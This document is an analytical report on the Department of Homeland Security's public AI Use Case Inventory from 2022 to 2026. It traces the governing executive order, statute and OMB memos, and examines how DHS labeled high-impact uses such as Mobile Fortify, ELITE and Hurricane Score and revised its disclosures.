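# The Department of Homeland Security's public AI inventory as a test of disclosure by security agencies

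## The disclosure rules and the inventories of 2022 to 2025

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is the US cabinet department responsible for border control, immigration, airport security, disaster relief and the protection of civilian computer networks. It does most of this work through agencies called components. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) inspects people and goods at ports of entry and patrols the border between them. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests, detains and deports people inside the country, and its Homeland Security Investigations branch pursues criminal cases. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers and baggage at airports. All three use artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2022, DHS has published a list of its AI uses, called the AI Use Case Inventory.

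Security agencies often argue that describing their tools publicly would teach people how to evade them. DHS has publicly described many of its tools, under rules that let it withhold what it considers sensitive. The inventory is therefore a practical test of how much a security agency can disclose, although DHS decides much of what the test covers.

Each entry in the inventory is a use case, meaning one application of AI to one task by one agency, so a single commercial product can appear several times. *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2024) gives each use case a name, a short summary, a topic area such as "law & justice", and a stage (pre-deployment, deployment or inactive). It also shows whether the use involves face recognition and whether it could affect people's safety or rights. Each use case has an ID number that stays the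 same when the name changes, so outsiders can follow it from one year to the next. Entry DHS-35, for example, covers CBP's Autonomous Surveillance Towers, which stand along the border and use AI to tell whether an object is a person. A downloadable spreadsheet adds dozens of fields covering each use's purpose, outputs, contracts and testing.

### The executive order, the statute and the two OMB memos

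President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 on December 3, 2020, and the Federal Register (2020) published it five days later. It required each agency to compile a yearly list of its "non-classified and non-sensitive" AI uses, including planned ones, and to publish the list within 120 days of finishing it. Sensitive uses are therefore excluded from the list, and agencies must publish the finished list only "to the extent practicable", while protecting privacy and sensitive law enforcement and national security information. The order defines neither "sensitive" nor "practicable". In ordinary use, law-enforcement-sensitive information is unclassified material that an agency withholds because its release might help people evade or obstruct law enforcement.

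The order exempts national security systems, research and development, and common commercial software that contains AI. It also gives nobody a right to sue over a missing entry. John Davisson, an attorney at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), told FedScoop, a news site on government technology, that agencies interpret the exemptions themselves and that the public cannot easily test what they withhold. He contrasted this with the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which people can request government records and sue for them. DHS published its first inventory in 2022, although agencies had to publish theirs by December 2021, according to *Agencies Begin to Comply with 2020 Executive Order on AI Transparency* (Winters, 2022).

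In December 2022 the U.S. Congress wrote the inventories into law through the *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), keeping the exceptions for sensitive information almost word for word. The act directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that writes the inventory rules, to require the inventories for five years, so the statutory duty ends around the start of 2028 unless Congress renews it. In a passage that applies only to DHS, the act gave the secretary 180 days to issue policies on buying and using AI that fully considered privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

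Neither the order nor the act required agencies to sort the uses in their public lists by risk. In March 2024, OMB's memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), known as M-24-10, required them to mark the uses that affect safety or rights and to report how they manage the risks. An AI use is *rights-impacting* if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision about a specific person or organization, and the decision has a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, liberties or privacy, equal opportunity, or access to government services. A use is *safety-impacting* if its output produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

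M-24-10 also listed categories of use, many of them in law enforcement, travel and immigration, that agencies had to presume were impacting. An agency's chief AI officer could rebut the presumption by finding that a particular use did not meet the definition. For every use that kept the label, the agency had until December 1, 2024, to adopt minimum risk management practices, including real-world testing, human oversight and monitoring for discrimination. Otherwise it had to stop the use, unless OMB granted an extension of up to a year or the chief AI officer waived a requirement. For uses too sensitive to list individually, agencies still had to release totals, including how many affected rights and safety, so outsiders would at least know how many uses were left out.

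The second Trump administration replaced the memo just over a year later. On April 3, 2025, OMB's new director, Russell Vought, issued M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which rescinds M-24-10 but keeps the annual public inventory. It merges the two labels into one, *high-impact*, which covers AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for an agency decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights, safety, access to services, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Some categories of use are still presumed high-impact, including face matching, social media monitoring and location tracking in law enforcement, and risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter or stay in the country. If an agency decides that a use in one of these categories doesn't meet the definition,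 the use is labeled *presumed high-impact but determined not*. Under the memo, a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact uses. They must test the system before deployment, monitor its performance afterwards, and write an impact assessment that a reviewer from outside the development team has checked. They must also train the operators and keep human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. People harmed by an AI-enabled decision should have access to timely human review and an appeal, "when appropriate", and users and the public should have a way to give feedback. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document these practices or safely discontinue the use. Small pilot programs are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The same officer can waive a practice that would raise overall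 risk or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. Agencies must publish a summary and justification of each waiver and each "determined not" decision, so far as law and government policy allow. M-24-10 required totals for unlisted uses, but M-25-21 does not.

The two memos are closer than the change of administration might suggest. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) bases the duty to publish on the act, the 2020 order and M-25-21 together, so the inventory does not depend on any single memo. After an executive order of September 29, 2026 promoted the term "super intelligence", the Commerce Department renamed its list the *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory* but still stated the duty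 to publish.

### The first two lists and the GAO audit

DHS's components identified 79 AI uses for the 2022 inventory, and the department published 21 of them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the process. The components sent their uses to the department's Chief Technology Officer Directorate, which removed any that did not meet the criteria, including those that were purely research or that a component had flagged as sensitive. The component that ran a tool therefore had a strong influence on whether the public learned of it.

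The list then grew to 50 uses by November 2023, and DHS later put the 2023 total at 67. A typical entry on the archived web page, DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, has little more than a summary of a paragraph or two, the AI techniques involved, the stage of development and an email address. The format did not indicate whether the tool could affect anyone's rights.

GAO's auditors also checked whether the two cybersecurity entries on the 2022 list were accurate. Both came from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), another DHS component. One described Automated Scoring and Feedback, a tool that attaches confidence scores to reports of cyber threats. The archived entry lists machine learning and natural language processing among the tool's techniques, but in July 2023, after several interviews and requests for documents, CISA staff told the auditors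 that it was not AI. The directorate had included it because it seemed to fit the broad legal definition. CISA staff did not know how to get an entry removed, and the tool was still on the list in November 2023.

One wrong entry out of two is too small a sample to estimate an error rate, but the cause of the error was not limited to that entry. DHS officials acknowledged to GAO that they did not confirm whether the uses components submitted were AI, and some components never replied when asked for corrections. The directorate's review could remove a use from the list, but it had no step to catch a false description. GAO's wider review of AI inventories at 23 civilian agencies, in December 2023, had already found that DHS's inventory lacked some required data elements.

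DHS agreed with all eight recommendations in the 2024 audit, the first of which was to verify the accuracy of what components submit. GAO's web page for the audit lists all eight as open, which means that GAO has not confirmed any action on them. DHS may have changed its practice in the meantime, and its next inventory went through a much more extensive review.

### The December 2024 inventory

DHS published its 2024 inventory on December 16, 2024, with an explanatory post. In *AI at DHS* (2024), Eric Hysen, then the department's chief AI officer, reported 158 active use cases and an increase in data fields from 17 to 54. The increase from 67 uses in 2023 overstates the growth in AI, since OMB now required agencies to list more kinds of use. It also understates the growth in some respects, because the 2023 list had included ideas that were never built and technologies that were not AI, and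 DHS had since merged some near-duplicates.

DHS keeps old entries on the list and marks them inactive, so active and total counts are easy to confuse. The component pages of January 2025 show 75 entries for CBP, 27 for ICE and 19 for TSA, including inactive uses, and 197 across the department. The American Immigration Council, an advocacy and research group, counted 59 active uses at CBP and 23 at ICE in a version that DHS released on April 30, 2025. "Active" includes tools still in development as well as those in daily use.

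Hysen labeled 39 uses as safety- or rights-impacting, 29 of which were deployed. Nearly half of the deployed uses involved face recognition or face capture. He also labeled ICE's Hurricane Score, which estimates the risk that a person under electronic monitoring will abscond. By DHS's account, 24 of the 29 met the minimum practices, and OMB gave the other five an extension to December 1, 2025. Those five were a CBP translation app, a CBP body scanner, two CBP tools for searching social media and other open sources (Babel and Fivecast ONYX), and an ICE tool that extracts faces from video evidence. DHS was already using these tools, and it wanted the extra time to get information from the vendors about training data, accuracy and monitoring.

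According to the post, the department's AI Governance Board directed DHS early in 2024 to disclose as many uses as possible, even where some details had to stay private. Officials reviewed the sensitive uses they had previously left off the list and concluded that they could publish at least something about every use that M-24-10 covered. DHS therefore saw no need to report totals for unlisted uses. If the officials' conclusion is right, DHS had withheld more than security required when it omitted the whole entry for any use a component flagged. This is DHS's own claim, and it applies only to uses the memo covers. The memo did not cover intelligence offices or national security systems. It also did not cover the Risk Classification Assessment, an ICE program that recommends whether to detain someone, because DHS found that the program only applies rules that people wrote and therefore is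 not AI.

### How outside groups judged the 2024 list

The list drew praise. In March 2025, *The Federation of American Scientists Calls on OMB* (Langevin, 2025) described the 2024 inventories as a major leap in government transparency, cited DHS's figures and urged OMB to keep the same level of detail. In January 2025, Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* called the expansion "a significant achievement" and found DHS ahead of its peers, but much of the article is about how few uses received the impact label.

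The dispute is about the words "a principal basis". DHS tended to conclude that the AI's output is not a principal basis for an action if a person reviews it before anyone acts. Hysen cleared the surveillance towers on this ground, because the AI only spots a human figure, and CBP agents look at each alert and decide what to do. Hysen wrote that the assessment would change if the system guessed who was a smuggler or sent out agents by itself. Just Security replied that the whole purpose of the towers is to start a chain of events that ends with people being found and detained, and that "a" principal basis need only be an important factor. The wording favors the critics, since an alert that sends agents to look at a spot in the desert is plainly an important factor in what follows. Hysen's reading does have a use, because without some such limit nearly everything at DHS would carry the label,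 which would then no longer distinguish a photo-quality checker from a risk score. Hysen conceded part of the point in practice by directing CBP to apply the minimum practices to the towers anyway because of public interest.

The think tank New America, in *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025), reported that DHS first classed 33% of its uses as safety- or rights-impacting and ended with 20%, against an average of 13% at other agencies. These percentages fit Hysen's counts, since 39 labeled uses are 20% of the 198 entries in New America's total, and adding the 27 uses that Hysen cleared brings the share to 33%. The "downgrade" therefore probably consisted of uses that were presumed to be safety- or rights-impacting until DHS rebutted the presumption, as M-24-10 allowed. Because the 198 entries include retired uses, the labeled share of active uses was higher, about 25%. DHS's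 inventory page gave the number of cleared uses as 24, while the accompanying post gave 27.

The missing answers are harder to excuse at CBP than elsewhere. Labeled CBP uses without an extension made up a third of the department's deployed labeled uses, and the risks field held the same paragraph for every one of them. It stated that DHS had identified and mitigated the risks, and that details "may be law enforcement sensitive". One of those uses was CBP One, a phone app through which people sought asylum appointments. As Just Security pointed out, DHS had already published extensive details of the app's AI in a privacy impact assessment, so blanket secrecy about its risks made little sense. ICE and US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the component that handles visas and asylum claims, did name risks in the same field, though often vaguely. The word "may" also suggests that CBP withheld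 the information before it had finished deciding whether it was sensitive.

New America also found that three important questions, on adverse impact, disparities between demographic groups and appeals, were unanswered in 90% of cases. A blank rate near 90% is roughly what one would expect, because M-24-10 called for the extra detail on risks only for labeled uses, uses not yet deployed did not have to follow the practices in full, and only 24 entries, about 12% of the total, had reached full compliance. The figures on documentation are more troubling. Just 19% of projects reported complete or widely available internal documentation of their models' training and evaluation. Contractors were involved in 95% of the uses, and only 16% of those contracted uses came with information on performance metrics. This is consistent with DHS's stated reason for the five extensions. Some answers were blank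 because vendors had not given the department the information, so it could not fill them in by choosing to disclose more.

Other gaps made it difficult to check entries against outside records. The advocacy group Just Futures Law reviewed the spreadsheet, and its director, Paromita Shah (2025), reported the results in *Five Findings from an Analysis*. She described blank fields on how tools worked, which companies made them and how DHS would monitor them. Contract numbers were often missing, and some of those present matched no procurement order. This is a serious defect in a public list, because readers use the contract number to get from a one-paragraph summary to the vendor, the price and the terms.

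Shah also objects to the label "retired", which DHS applied both to uses that had ended and to uses it removed from the inventory after deciding they were not AI. Software in the second group may still be running. DHS's explanation does not settle this, because the inventory page describes inactive entries as uses that DHS no longer employs, while Hysen's post mentions old entries that were never AI. Shah suspects that many social media tools remain in service under such labels, including one called GOST that DHS lists as retired in 2022, but cites no document that proves it. Shah does credit the list with revealing tools that DHS had never named before, and pressure from civil rights groups with ending some programs, such as one that analyzed the text of asylum applications.

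DHS kept revising the 2024 inventory after the change of administration. In the April 30, 2025 version, the American Immigration Council found 105 active uses at the immigration agencies and the department's headquarters. Of these, 27 were labeled rights-impacting, including 14 at CBP and five at ICE, and another 28 were too new to assess. M-25-21 had already abolished the label by then. DHS revised the inventory again in July 2025 and first published the new high-impact category in its January 2026 inventory.

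## What the January 2026 inventory revealed about ICE, CBP and TSA

DHS published its next inventory on January 28, 2026, during a large immigration enforcement operation in Minneapolis. The list has 238 entries, more than half of them from CBP (83) and ICE (51), according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). ICE's total nearly doubled in a year. Law enforcement is the largest category, with 86 entries, including 49 from CBP and 29 from ICE. DHS labeled 35 of those 86 entries high-impact.

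News reports gave two sets of totals for the labels. Hendrix's *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (2026), which ran in Tech Policy Press, the nonprofit publication he edits, counted every entry in the inventory. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted only active uses, which had risen nearly 37% since July 2025.

| Label | All entries | Active uses | Difference |
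|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 55 | 51 | 4 |
| Presumed high-impact but determined not | 49 | 46 | 3 |
| Not high-impact | 134 | 108 | 26 |
| Total | 238 | 205 | 33 |

The active figures better reflect what DHS is doing now, although they still include tools in development. DHS rebutted OMB's presumption for 46 of the 97 active uses with one of the first two labels, or 47%. In December 2024 it had done so for 27 of 66, or 41%, but the definitions changed in between, so the increase is only weak evidence that DHS now rebuts the presumption more often.

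Whether a tool is labeled high-impact largely determines how much else the public can read about it. Hendrix found that the risk management fields were more than 80% empty. As in 2024, most of the blanks are probably due to the labels, since 77% of the entries are not labeled high-impact.

### Typical entries

ICE's new uses include several for handling large volumes of text and images. In one, listed as *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, a large language model summarizes tips submitted through a web form so that staff can find urgent cases faster. The product comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company new to the DHS inventory, and DHS labels the use not high-impact. Another new ICE tool, which DHS labels high-impact, uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants' resumes. ICE began using it in January 2026, before finishing its testing or impact assessment. The inventory also still lists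 the Hurricane Score, the absconding-risk model from the 2024 list.

CBP's entries include Open Source and Social Media Analysis, which uses the vendor NexisXplore to search posts and images for material about a person. It can also find phone numbers and email addresses that CBP did not have, which an analyst then compares with government records. In an entry for a NexisXplore tool that has been running since January 2025, DHS answered "No" when asked whether it involves personally identifiable information, which is hard to reconcile with software that searches social media.

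TSA's entries are closer to what travelers already see. Body scanners send millimeter waves through a passenger's clothing, and an algorithm processes the data to find hidden objects. Biometric Update's *DHS S&T Screening at Speed steps toward improved TSA passenger experience* describes a higher-definition version in development. At some checkpoints, TSA PreCheck members can have a camera match their face instead of showing an identity document. TSA promises on its *Touchless ID* page to delete their data 24 hours after the scheduled departure. Travelers who decline get a standard identity check. TSA also listed AskTSA, an assistant that sorts customer questions for its staff.

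TSA risks little by disclosing tools like these, because passengers stand in front of the equipment and can refuse the face scan. Hendrix counts at least 23 uses across the department that involve face recognition or something similar. They range from checking whether a photo is good enough for a work permit to Mobile Fortify, which helps agents identify people they stop on the street.

### Mobile Fortify

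Mobile Fortify is a phone app that compares a person's face or fingerprints with government records. The technology news site 404 Media revealed it on June 26, 2025, from leaked ICE emails, according to EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025). The app's Privacy Threshold Analysis, the short review in which DHS decides whether a system needs a full privacy impact assessment, also became public before the inventory came out. EPIC says that the review found the app needed a full assessment, but that privacy officers at CBP and ICE decided that "existing privacy documentation is sufficient".

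The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* summarizes a privacy document under which people cannot opt out of a scan and the government keeps the photos for 15 years. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* had also reported that CBP developed the app and supports ICE as a technical service provider.

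The app was already publicly known, but the inventory officially answered questions about it that reporters had been unable to settle. It identified the vendor as NEC, a Japanese technology company whose NeoFace software turns a face into a numerical template and compares it with stored ones. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* notes that outsiders had wondered since the first reports whose technology the app used.

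DHS's *Mobile Fortify* entry for ICE also describes how data flows through the app. An agent captures a face, a contactless fingerprint or a photo of an identity document. The app sends it to CBP, which submits it to government matching systems. The app then shows the agent any possible matches those systems return, with biographic details. Other software extracts text from identity documents for further checks. ICE states that it does not own the matching models, did not train, test or evaluate them, and has no contract with NEC. It refers readers to CBP's separate entry for details of the models.

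The entry for Mobile Fortify gives a start date of May 20, 2025, five weeks before 404 Media's report and eight months before DHS listed the app. DHS revised its 2024 inventory in July 2025, when the app was already in use, but the revised list did not include it. Because the inventory is yearly, an app can go unlisted for this long even when an agency follows the rules.

ICE labeled the app high-impact, so the seven minimum practices applied. In January 2026 it marked all of them as in progress, from pre-deployment testing to the appeal process. The app had been deployed eight months earlier, so it went into use before that testing was complete. ICE had not identified the app's potential impacts and wrote that it would do so during the impact assessment. In Tech Policy Press's copy of the entry, the field for operator training repeats the answer about monitoring word for word, including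 a misspelling. OMB's rules gave agencies until April 2026 to comply, so none of this yet broke them, but agents were already using the app on people who had no appeal process if it was wrong.

WIRED reported in February 2026 that ICE had used the app 100,000 times in the field, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* (2026) describes one such use, which came up in a federal lawsuit over arrests without warrants. An officer photographed the lead plaintiff, and the app returned only a "similar person". The officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not", and a second search returned somebody else. Judge Mustafa Kasubhai noted that only fingerprinting would have given certainty. ICE, by contrast, has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status, according to Hendrix.

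DHS's next version of the list, dated June 12, 2026, has a new answer on monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) quotes it in full: "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." ICE gives no monitoring results or performance rate. The letters before the January answers, such as "b) In-progress", suggest officials choose them from a menu. If so, the form is part of the problem, because it records whether monitoring exists but leaves little room for what the monitoring found.

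An error rate would be more useful to the public than the assurance. Face-matching software can miss someone whose photo is in the database, or it can return another person's record. If the person has no photo in the database, any match is wrong. An agent who trusts a false match may detain the wrong person, so the most important figure is how often the app returns false matches in field conditions, with poor light and moving faces. At this scale, even a low rate would affect many people. If 1% of 100,000 searches returned the wrong record, agents would have seen 1,000 wrong names. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported that DHS plans to issue the technology to local police, so more people may be exposed to such errors.

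GAO found in February 2026 that the January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes. An agency can therefore complete the inventory to GAO's satisfaction without giving the public any measure of whether a tool works. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's own minimal transparency standards.

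### ELITE

ELITE, short for Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement, is a Palantir product. Enforcement and Removal Operations, the ICE branch that makes deportation arrests, has used it since June 7, 2025.

As DHS's inventory entry describes it, Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting (ELITE) resembles clerical software. Criminal records and warrants often contain addresses in messy text that is slow to read. Commercial large language models extract the addresses and put them in a standard format, producing what DHS calls "enriched leads". Officers review the leads, decide which are worth acting on and share those with other offices. DHS says the providers trained the models on public data, and that in operation they use ICE records from several sources, including the agency's main enforcement database.

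About two weeks before the inventory came out, 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* had given a much broader account of the tool, based on internal ICE material, procurement records and an ICE official's sworn testimony. ELITE fills a map with potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each person and gives a "confidence score" for their current address. Some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services. 404 Media later published a version of the user guide in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE, the Tool Palantir Made*. The guide describes ELITE as "a targeting tool", with functions that range from finding people to having supervisors approve the selections officers will act on.

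The inventory entry for ELITE omits the map, the dossiers, the confidence score and the health department's data. Both accounts can still be accurate, because the inventory lists uses of AI rather than whole products. If the language model only extracts addresses and conventional software draws the map, DHS can describe the AI correctly and still leave out most of what officers do with the tool. The entry does not explain how ELITE calculates the confidence score, so it is unclear whether the score should have been included. Just Futures Law has since sued ICE for records on its Palantir tools, as 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE* reports.

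The official, an officer in an ICE unit that looks for fugitives, testified in the same Oregon case that agents would rather go to a densely populated area than to a single pin on the map with perhaps a 10% chance that the person lived there. 404 Media concluded that ICE uses ELITE to choose neighborhoods to raid. According to Kasubhai's opinion of February 27, 2026, as reported by Biometric Update, the app plotted people with an "immigration nexus". That could mean any earlier contact with the immigration authorities, so the map could include immigrants who had since become citizens. An officer described the app as "kind of like Google Maps" and said its leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate".

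The testimony is good evidence that officers use ELITE to decide where to look, but weaker evidence that an address from ELITE led directly to any of the arrests in the case. According to the opinion, the team went to an apartment complex in Woodburn after receiving "intelligence" from ICE's Portland office. One officer called the site "target rich" in a group thread, but this referred to vehicles parked there whose owners had a criminal or immigration record. The officers then checked license plates and followed a van without confirming who was driving. Kasubhai found that ICE had probably made unlawful arrests without warrants in Oregon and issued a preliminary injunction.

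### Human review and the "principal basis" test

DHS presumed ELITE was high-impact, then decided it was not. DHS gives two main reasons in the entry. First, ELITE's outputs are "limited to normalized address data", which officers use as one input. Second, officers review and validate those outputs before deciding what to do, and they base enforcement decisions on the full investigation. DHS therefore concludes that the output is not a principal basis for any decision with significant effects. According to FedScoop, DHS gives similar reasons for most of the uses it cleared.

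Officer review alone does not justify leaving ELITE out of the high-impact category. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, and in January 2026 DHS applied the label to other tools whose output people review. For example, agents see Mobile Fortify's possible matches before they act, and officers weigh the Hurricane Score "along with many other factors", according to its entry.

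An extracted address only repeats what a document already contains, whereas a face match is a claim about who someone is and a risk score is an estimate of how that person may behave. For the narrow task that DHS describes, an officer can check the address against the warrant in seconds, and the decision to pursue the person may be made elsewhere. Even so, officers act on the address, and a mistake can send them to the wrong household.

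Froude, a research analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward, argues in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026) that people can't review an AI output without being influenced by it. She says that by the time officers see a result, the system has already selected its sources, left out other information and framed the answer. Officers can't disregard what they have seen, she argues, so it becomes part of the basis for what they do next. Her main example is CBP's surveillance towers, where agents review the alerts but no one reviews what the system left out. Just Security had raised a related objection to the 2024 list, that people tend to defer to automated outputs.

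Froude is right that review can catch a bad lead but cannot recover a good one that the software never showed. This matters most for ELITE as the user guide describes it, because a map and a score direct users' attention to some places and away from others. It matters less for address extraction, because reviewers can still check the source document. Her argument is too broad if it treats any influence as enough to make an output "a principal basis", because every search engine influences its users. She also overstates when she writes that DHS has declined to classify its AI-driven immigration enforcement tools as high-impact, because Mobile Fortify has that label.

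Records of how officers use ELITE could settle much of this. ICE could log how often officers correct or reject a lead, and which other sources they consult first. Frequent rejections for independent reasons would support DHS's position, but frequent acceptance would be ambiguous, because officers might be deferring to the software or the leads might be right. A controlled test could separate those explanations. Officers would work through the same case files with and without ELITE's output, which would include some deliberate errors. Researchers would measure how many errors the officers caught and whether the output changed which locations they chose. ICE could also publish the share of operations whose location came from ELITE, and how often officers found the person at the address, for each level of confidence score.

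The Oregon testimony provides only a little of this evidence, from one state. An officer who considers the leads inaccurate has a reason to check them, which supports DHS's argument. But ICE used the app to choose areas anyway, and another agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. That target leaves less time for the careful review that DHS's argument depends on.

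DHS has determined that ELITE is not high-impact, so ICE does not have to carry out the minimum practices, which would produce some of the missing evidence about whether that determination was correct.

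## The 2026 revision and the loss of earlier answers

When DHS published its January 2026 list, agencies had about nine weeks until April 3, the deadline for meeting the minimum practices or stopping a high-impact use. OMB also required them to update their public lists to show the result. But agencies have to answer the questions about safeguards on OMB's form only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. They can skip those questions for uses in development, in a pilot or in retirement, and for uses they no longer consider high-impact. An agency with an unfinished safeguard could therefore either finish it or change the use's stage or label so that the question no longer applied.

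Agencies did both, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, whose reporters contacted 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. The Department of Energy relabeled two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact. DHS, the Justice Department and several other agencies posted no update in April. A partial government shutdown had restricted DHS's work for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that the shutdown was no excuse because officials had known the deadline was coming. The shutdown is a better explanation for publishing the file late than for running tools without safeguards.

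Agencies could also avoid the minimum practices through waivers. OMB wanted waiver totals to include those for uses withheld from the inventory, but in April FedScoop found hardly any waivers. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that an October change lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, including the bans on certain uses. The change concerns DHS's own directive, so OMB's conditions for waiving the minimum practices should still apply.

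### What DHS changed

The revised DHS list is dated June 12, 2026, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported in mid-July that the department had posted it that week. The dates could both be right if DHS finished the file a month before publishing it. One tool on the list went live on June 11, which is consistent with DHS finishing the file on June 12. DHS was at least ten weeks late by either date.

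By then, DHS had filled in most of the safeguard answers for its high-impact uses. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that works on civil liberties and technology, asked what had been happening with those uses between April and July. The list doesn't show this, because the form has no field for when a safeguard took effect. If a component didn't finish testing a tool until June, it should have stopped using that tool in April unless it had a waiver.

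CBP changed the label on its Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity tool from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no reason and erased the safeguard answers it had published in January. Tom Bowman, a lawyer at CDT, called this possibly "the most troubling entry in the set", because CBP had done the work and then deleted the evidence. Failing to give a reason is the clearer fault, since M-25-21 generally requires one. Erasing the answers probably broke no rule, because OMB's form no longer required them once the label changed, although the guidance contained no instruction to remove them.

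DHS made the same change to the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use to search visa applicants' records and which uses facial recognition to detect fraud. This time it gave a reason, saying that the output is not a principal basis for any decision. Stating the reason allows critics to dispute it, as they have for ELITE.

ICE's License Plate Capture and Analysis tool had been in operation since September 2025. In the revised list, ICE moved it back to a pilot without explanation and deleted the safeguard answers. Little information was lost, because every answer had been "in-progress". The new stage matters more, because OMB exempts pilots from the minimum practices, but only if they are limited in scale and duration. Even then, agencies should apply the practices "where practicable". ICE may have cut the program back to a small trial, or it may have changed only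 the word in the spreadsheet. There is reason to suspect the second, because the change removed the need to finish safeguards that were still incomplete shortly before the deadline.

The entry for ICE's Real-Time Language Translation Services changed in the opposite direction, from pre-deployment in the January list to deployed since June 2025 in the revised list. Bowman praised the new entry as "what a good disclosure looks like", because it names the vendor, the risks and the steps ICE takes to reduce them. He also pointed out that ICE had used a high-impact tool in immigration interviews for a year before the inventory revealed it. The incorrect pre-deployment label also excused ICE from answering the safeguard questions in January.

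Bowman thought ICE had hidden the tool, "intentionally or not". A similar error at the Coast Guard makes carelessness more plausible. FLIR 280 HD, which helps crews spot people in distress in the water, had been operational since September 2024, but the January list described it as a pilot. The Coast Guard had little obvious reason to conceal a rescue tool.

TSA's Answer Engine, a screening tool, was the only use that DHS raised to high-impact. Bowman said that in this case "the inventory got more honest". DHS described the tool's safeguards but marked the appeal process as not applicable. Bowman objected that the tool could contribute to someone being refused travel or detained, which is when a person would most want an appeal.

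DHS also deleted the entry for AskTSA, the customer-service assistant, without saying why. If TSA had stopped using it, OMB's guidance required the next inventory to list it as retired. The deletion may still have been allowed, because agencies can report some common commercial uses as a group, including software that sorts incoming email, and AskTSA did similar work.

Both CDT analysts gave DHS some credit. Bowman said it deserved praise for revisiting the list instead of "letting it gather dust for a year", and Anex-Ries thought other agencies could learn from the attempt. Without the revision, readers would still have believed the translation tool was unused. But the update was mandatory, and Veterans Affairs, Labor, NASA and others had posted theirs in April.

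### Hurricane Score from 2019 to 2026

The revision also retired four uses, including two high-impact ones at ICE. One was the resume-screening tool that ICE had started using only in January. The other was Hurricane Score, which had been running for more than seven years.

ICE used Hurricane Score in its Alternatives to Detention program, which monitors people while their immigration cases proceed instead of detaining them. According to the January 2026 entry, *Hurricane Score*, ICE built the model in-house, began using it in February 2019 and trained it on inactive cases to identify patterns that had preceded absconding. At periodic case reviews, an officer or analyst entered details about a participant, and the model returned a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores indicating higher estimated risk. Officers could weigh the score when deciding whether to tighten or relax the person's monitoring.

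Hysen described the score in an October 2024 letter to Just Futures Law, which the Associated Press obtained and reported on in a story carried by Fortune (2024). In his December post, Hysen explained that he had labeled the tool rights-impacting because it was one of many factors in officers' decisions. DHS later applied a narrower reading to ELITE, which it cleared partly because officers treat its output as one input among several.

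The label triggered a review, which found that almost six years after ICE began using the scores, it was not testing them sufficiently for bias. The rules thus prompted a test that ICE should already have been doing, in which Hysen's team and ICE compared scores with records of who had absconded. Hysen reported that accuracy did not vary meaningfully by age, gender or nation of origin, but he gave no figures, so outsiders could not check the result.

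That test would not have caught the problem Mackler (2026) raises in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*. The model used a person's existing level of monitoring as an input, so someone under closer supervision was more likely to get a high score, which could then justify even closer supervision. A model can have this flaw and still be equally accurate for every age group and nationality.

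The existing level of monitoring may also be useful information, since officers presumably watch people more closely when they have reason for concern. But a mistaken early decision could then be treated as evidence at the next review. Closer monitoring also probably detects more violations, and Hysen listed the number of violations among the inputs, so monitoring could influence the model's output that way too. To measure either effect, ICE would have to compare people with similar histories who had been under different levels of supervision, and run the model with and without the monitoring input.

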